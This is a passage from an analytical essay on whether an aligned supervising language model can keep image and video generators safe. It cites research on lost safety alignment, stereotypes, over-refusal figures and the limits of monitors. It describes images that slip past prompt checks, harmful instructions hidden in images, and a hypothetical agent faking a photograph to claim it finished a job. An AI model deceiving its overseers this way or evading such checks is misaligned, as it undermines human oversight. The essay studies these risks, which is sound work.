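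A better test would be to ask one model to describe a scene in writing and to draw the same scene. If it refused to write a scene that presents a lynching as entertainment but agreed to draw it, its alignment would have failed to carry over from text to images.

#### Losing alignment while learning to draw

An open-weight model can also lose the alignment it had in text. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared unified models with the language models they were built on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 98.1% of malicious requests for text. Among three unified models built on it, Show-o2 did so for 89.4%, Tar-7B for 66.0% and Bagel for 51.4%.

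Peng and colleagues looked for the cause in the first word of each answer. They added up the probabilities that each model assigned to words that typically begin a refusal. Over 630 harmful prompts, this total averaged 94.2% in the original Qwen model, 17.3% in Tar-7B, and less than 0.002% in Bagel. The prompts included no pictures, so poor vision can't explain the drop.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest a smaller loss. In their test of written requests, Bagel gave harmful answers 54.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, which cannot draw and is related to the original model. In Peng and colleagues' test, a version of Qwen2.5-VL was safe 98.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues deliberately avoided openly harmful wording, which probably explains much of the difference. Learning to draw seems to have removed Bagel's habit of refusing openly harmful requests, but the Qwen models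 had never handled veiled ones well.

This loss of safety isn't inevitable. GPT-4o responded safely in 94.6% of Peng and colleagues' tests, although it wasn't tested on image generation, and Gemini responded safely in 87.2% across all seven kinds of task. Other researchers had already found that further training can undo a model's safety training, whatever the new skill. Developers who teach an aligned language model to draw therefore can't assume it will stay aligned, but they could include examples of refusals in the same training.

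#### Biases that carry over

Some norms, including questionable ones, appear in both text and images. Balestri cites earlier work in which ChatGPT-4o treated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content, and showed a similar imbalance in its images. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found political leanings in both ChatGPT's text and its images, although their strength and direction varied by theme.

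The format of a picture also matters. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 English and Korean prompts that introduce two people and leave open which of them a description fits. One prompt, for example, doesn't specify whether a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. Four commercial generators from OpenAI and Google turned each prompt into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labelled each result as following a stereotype, reversing it or leaving the answer open.

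On average, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype, roughly as many as the stories written by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For storyboards the share rose by 9.6 percentage points, and for comics by 18.2 points. The researchers conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but their detailed figures suggest another explanation. About 62% of the photos left the matter open, compared with only 18% of the comics. Among results that did settle it, the share that followed the stereotype was

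photos: 25.9 ÷ (100 − 62.5) ≈ 69%

comics: 44.1 ÷ (100 − 18.3) ≈ 54%

Comics contained more stereotypes than photos, mainly because a story has to show who failed. Among the images that showed who failed, comics reversed the stereotype more often than photos did.

Counting roles still misses some of the bias. When the truck driver failed, the story tended to blame confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, it was usually because he or she was too busy. Some comics had captions rejecting a stereotype, such as one saying that people of all shapes eat vegetables. Park, Min and colleagues suspect that safety training produced these captions. If so, alignment changed the text more easily than the drawings, which often still showed stereotyped clothes and props.

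### What a language model leaves open

A supervising model can settle some of these details in the prompt, but it can't specify everything. Park, Min and colleagues made 24 clips of three test scenarios with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. In one clip, Veo added canned laughter after the truck driver failed. A prompt could have forbidden the laughter, but only if its writer had thought of it.

The language model may also add bias itself. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt with four that use simpler text encoders. Each generator made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from "A botanist" to long descriptions. The bias score measured how far the people in the pictures departed from equal shares by sex, age, ethnicity and appearance, excluding any attributes the prompt specified.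 The generators with language models followed prompts better but had higher bias scores at every level of prompt detail.

That comparison can't establish that language models caused the bias, because the two groups of generators also differ in training data and size. Equal shares are a disputed standard too. In their next, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers usually give the language model to process together with the user's words. This weakened the association between neutral job titles and gender in the numbers passed to the image network, before any drawing began. When the researchers turned those numbers back into text, the text often mentioned a person's sex, and it matched the demographics of the finished pictures 64% of the time. That match is modest, so the image network probably has a large influence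 on the demographics as well.

Specifying one feature could also reduce variety in others. A request for "a female civil engineer" often produced pictures of white women with blonde hair. A system that added "female" to some prompts to correct the share of women could therefore make the pictures less varied in other ways.

Park, An and colleagues then used the language model to reduce the bias. Their method, FairPro, has the model list the stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger and write new instructions that keep what the user specified and vary the rest. The image network doesn't change. FairPro reduced the bias score at every level of detail and increased Qwen-Image's running time by only 5%. Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of how well pictures match their prompts fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874. This is good evidence for the controller argument, because better instructions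 improved the defaults without any training.

However, variety improved more in some generators than in others. For neutral prompts, the average similarity between pictures fell from 0.871 to 0.744 in SANA 1.5 but only from 0.895 to 0.856 in Qwen-Image, so some generators may need more than better instructions.

Checking pictures one at a time can't solve this problem either, because every picture of a male chief executive can pass the check even if no woman ever appears. The company has to set a policy across conversations, for instance by having software choose unspecified features at random. A language model could then override the random choice when it makes no sense, as with German soldiers in 1943. That would avoid Gemini's mistake of 2024, but someone would still have to decide how often each feature should appear.

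### What supervision adds

OpenAI has published two measurements of what a supervising language model contributes to safety. In March 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image feature with and without refusals by the chat model, while keeping the other checks on. Many of the test conversations came from people who had tried to get around the safeguards:

| Test | Unsafe results without → with refusals | Permitted requests refused without → with refusals |
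|---|---|---|
| Conversations written by human testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Conversations generated automatically | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Prompts based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

In the first test, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled the refusal of permitted requests. On the realistic prompts, they had little effect on either problem. So a language model that seems well aligned in conversation could still judge image requests poorly.

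A year later, thinking mode did better because it turned harmful requests into safe ones, but the forbidden pictures it still produced were much harder to recognise from the request. According to OpenAI, the check on prompts would have caught only 47.8% of them, compared with 77.2% of those from instant mode. The check on finished pictures would have caught 76.9%.

This counts against the first premise of the controller argument. After a language model had handled the requests it recognised as harmful, a second check of the words missed more than half of the remaining forbidden pictures. Checking the pictures themselves worked considerably better.

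### Training the checker

The third premise is that a language model can also examine the images. Modern ones can interpret pictures, but safety training on text doesn't fully prepare them for harmful content in images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) describes a test of three multimodal reasoning models that had received written safety guidance. The researchers presented harmful instructions either as text or inside an image. LLaVA-CoT never gave a harmful response to the text but did so for 51.5% of the images. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL the share rose from 2.0% to 21.0%, and for R1-OneVision from 25.3% to 39.2%. The test used only 100 examples, and larger models may do better, but the gap appeared in all three models.

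Models may also be poor judges of their own pictures. Lee and colleagues asked unified models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared the answers with those of outside judges. Most of the leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5 produced the fewest harmful results but still scored low on this measure. In the Brennan Center's election tests, most chatbots failed to identify their own fakes.

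OpenAI therefore relies on its specially trained monitor rather than an ordinary chat model to check pictures. For GPT-4o's images, it also built a classifier to tell whether an uploaded picture contains a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it found 97% of the realistic children, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as showing a child did so, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. More recently, OpenAI has listed a separate model card for a classifier of child abuse images.

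OpenAI also tested the monitor for Images 2.0 on 772 images that fell under the company's image-specific biological rules. The monitor did about as well as OpenAI's equivalent checks on text. An image checker can evidently match text checks, at least for one subject, if the developer gives it suitable rules and training.

A defender of the controller argument can accept all this, because the checker is still a multimodal language model and the generator is unchanged. But aligning the language model now includes writing standards for pictures, collecting pictures to train on, and testing the results. Much of the distinct work has moved from the generator to the checker. This has practical advantages, since a company can correct a checker's rules without retraining its generator and use the same checker for several generators.

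### Generators without a controller

None of this helps when people run an open-weight generator without the checks, even if it uses a language model to encode prompts. The open unified models can write replies, but the ones Peng and colleagues tested refused none of the harmful requests for pictures. The models' software sends such requests straight to the drawing stage, so the model has no chance to decline in words. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the results were still safe. Since the models never refused, those results must have been safe because of what the models drew, and some may have been safe because the model couldn't draw what the user wanted.

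A developer can publish a controller together with the generator. FairPro shows that even new default instructions could reduce accidental stereotypes for anyone who keeps the developer's settings. But someone who wants forbidden pictures can remove the controller, just as users could disable Stable Diffusion's filter, so a controller cannot prevent deliberate misuse of open-weight models.

### Goals, deception and loss of control

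So far, alignment has meant fairness, safety and respect for the people shown. Many alignment researchers worry more about AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, deceive people to achieve them, and escape human control. If generators posed those dangers in a new form, aligning a separate language model would not be enough.

There is little reason to think that an ordinary image generator has aims of its own. It receives a prompt, produces a picture and stops. It has no record of what happened to earlier pictures and can't act on the world. A person can use its output to deceive others even if the generator has no aims. Some people add that language models deserve more concern because many animals have seen better than humans for hundreds of millions of years without rivalling what humans achieved through language. The comparison is suggestive, but unlike an animal's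 eyes, a generator can often be used by a separate planner that reasons in words.

OpenAI has tested image models for some dangerous capabilities. For Images 2.0, it argued that such models can't create and execute code in a way that would allow large cyberattacks or help AI improve itself. For version 2.5, it kept this argument for self-improvement but tested cyber and biological abilities directly. It adapted questions it already used for language models and told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer. Graders scored only the answer. Neither model crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold, but the company applied the corresponding biological safeguards as a precaution.

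This is a sensible way to test whether an image could contain dangerous instructions, but it doesn't test for goals or deception, and it measures what the image model can work out alone. In thinking mode, a reasoning model can find the answer first so that the generator only has to draw it. The language model's capabilities therefore matter more for the combined system.

The serious risks are also easier to trace to the language model. Suppose an AI agent uses an image generator to fake a photograph as proof that it finished a job. The generator makes the deception more convincing, but the agent chose to deceive. Aligning the agent is the natural remedy, so cases like this best support the argument that an aligned controller is enough. The line between controller and generator is less clear when a language model generates images natively, because the same model may do both jobs. Even then,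 its ability to use tools is more dangerous than its ability to generate images.

#### When a video becomes a plan

Video generators can influence conduct more directly. Some robotics researchers use them for planning. The generator receives a picture of the current scene and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and generates a video of the task being done. Another model then works out which movements would make the robot follow the video.

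When a robot copies a generated video, an unrequested detail can become an action. Even if the instruction doesn't mention the child beside the table, the video still shows the robot's arm passing either close to her or well clear. A default that would be merely unfortunate in an advert could injure someone. Realism also matters for safety, because a robot that copies an impossible movement may drop the cup or hit something.

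A planner can go further and generate many videos, score how well each one achieves the goal, and follow the best. The scoring now gives the system something like a goal, even though the generator has none. It also favours the generator's mistakes. Suppose 1% of videos contain an impossible shortcut, such as the cup passing through the edge of the shelf, and these get the highest scores. With n videos, the chance that at least one contains a shortcut is

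1 − 0.99^n

The chance of this is 1% with one video but about 63% with 100, and if it happens, the planner would choose a shortcut. Generating more videos to find a better plan therefore raises the risk of choosing a bad one.

An aligned language model could help by rejecting dangerous instructions and inspecting the chosen video. But it would have to notice when an arm passes too close to a child or a cup moves impossibly, and neither task depends mainly on language. Developers would also need to train the generator on what robots can safely do, and to limit the robot's speed and force with controls that don't depend on the video.
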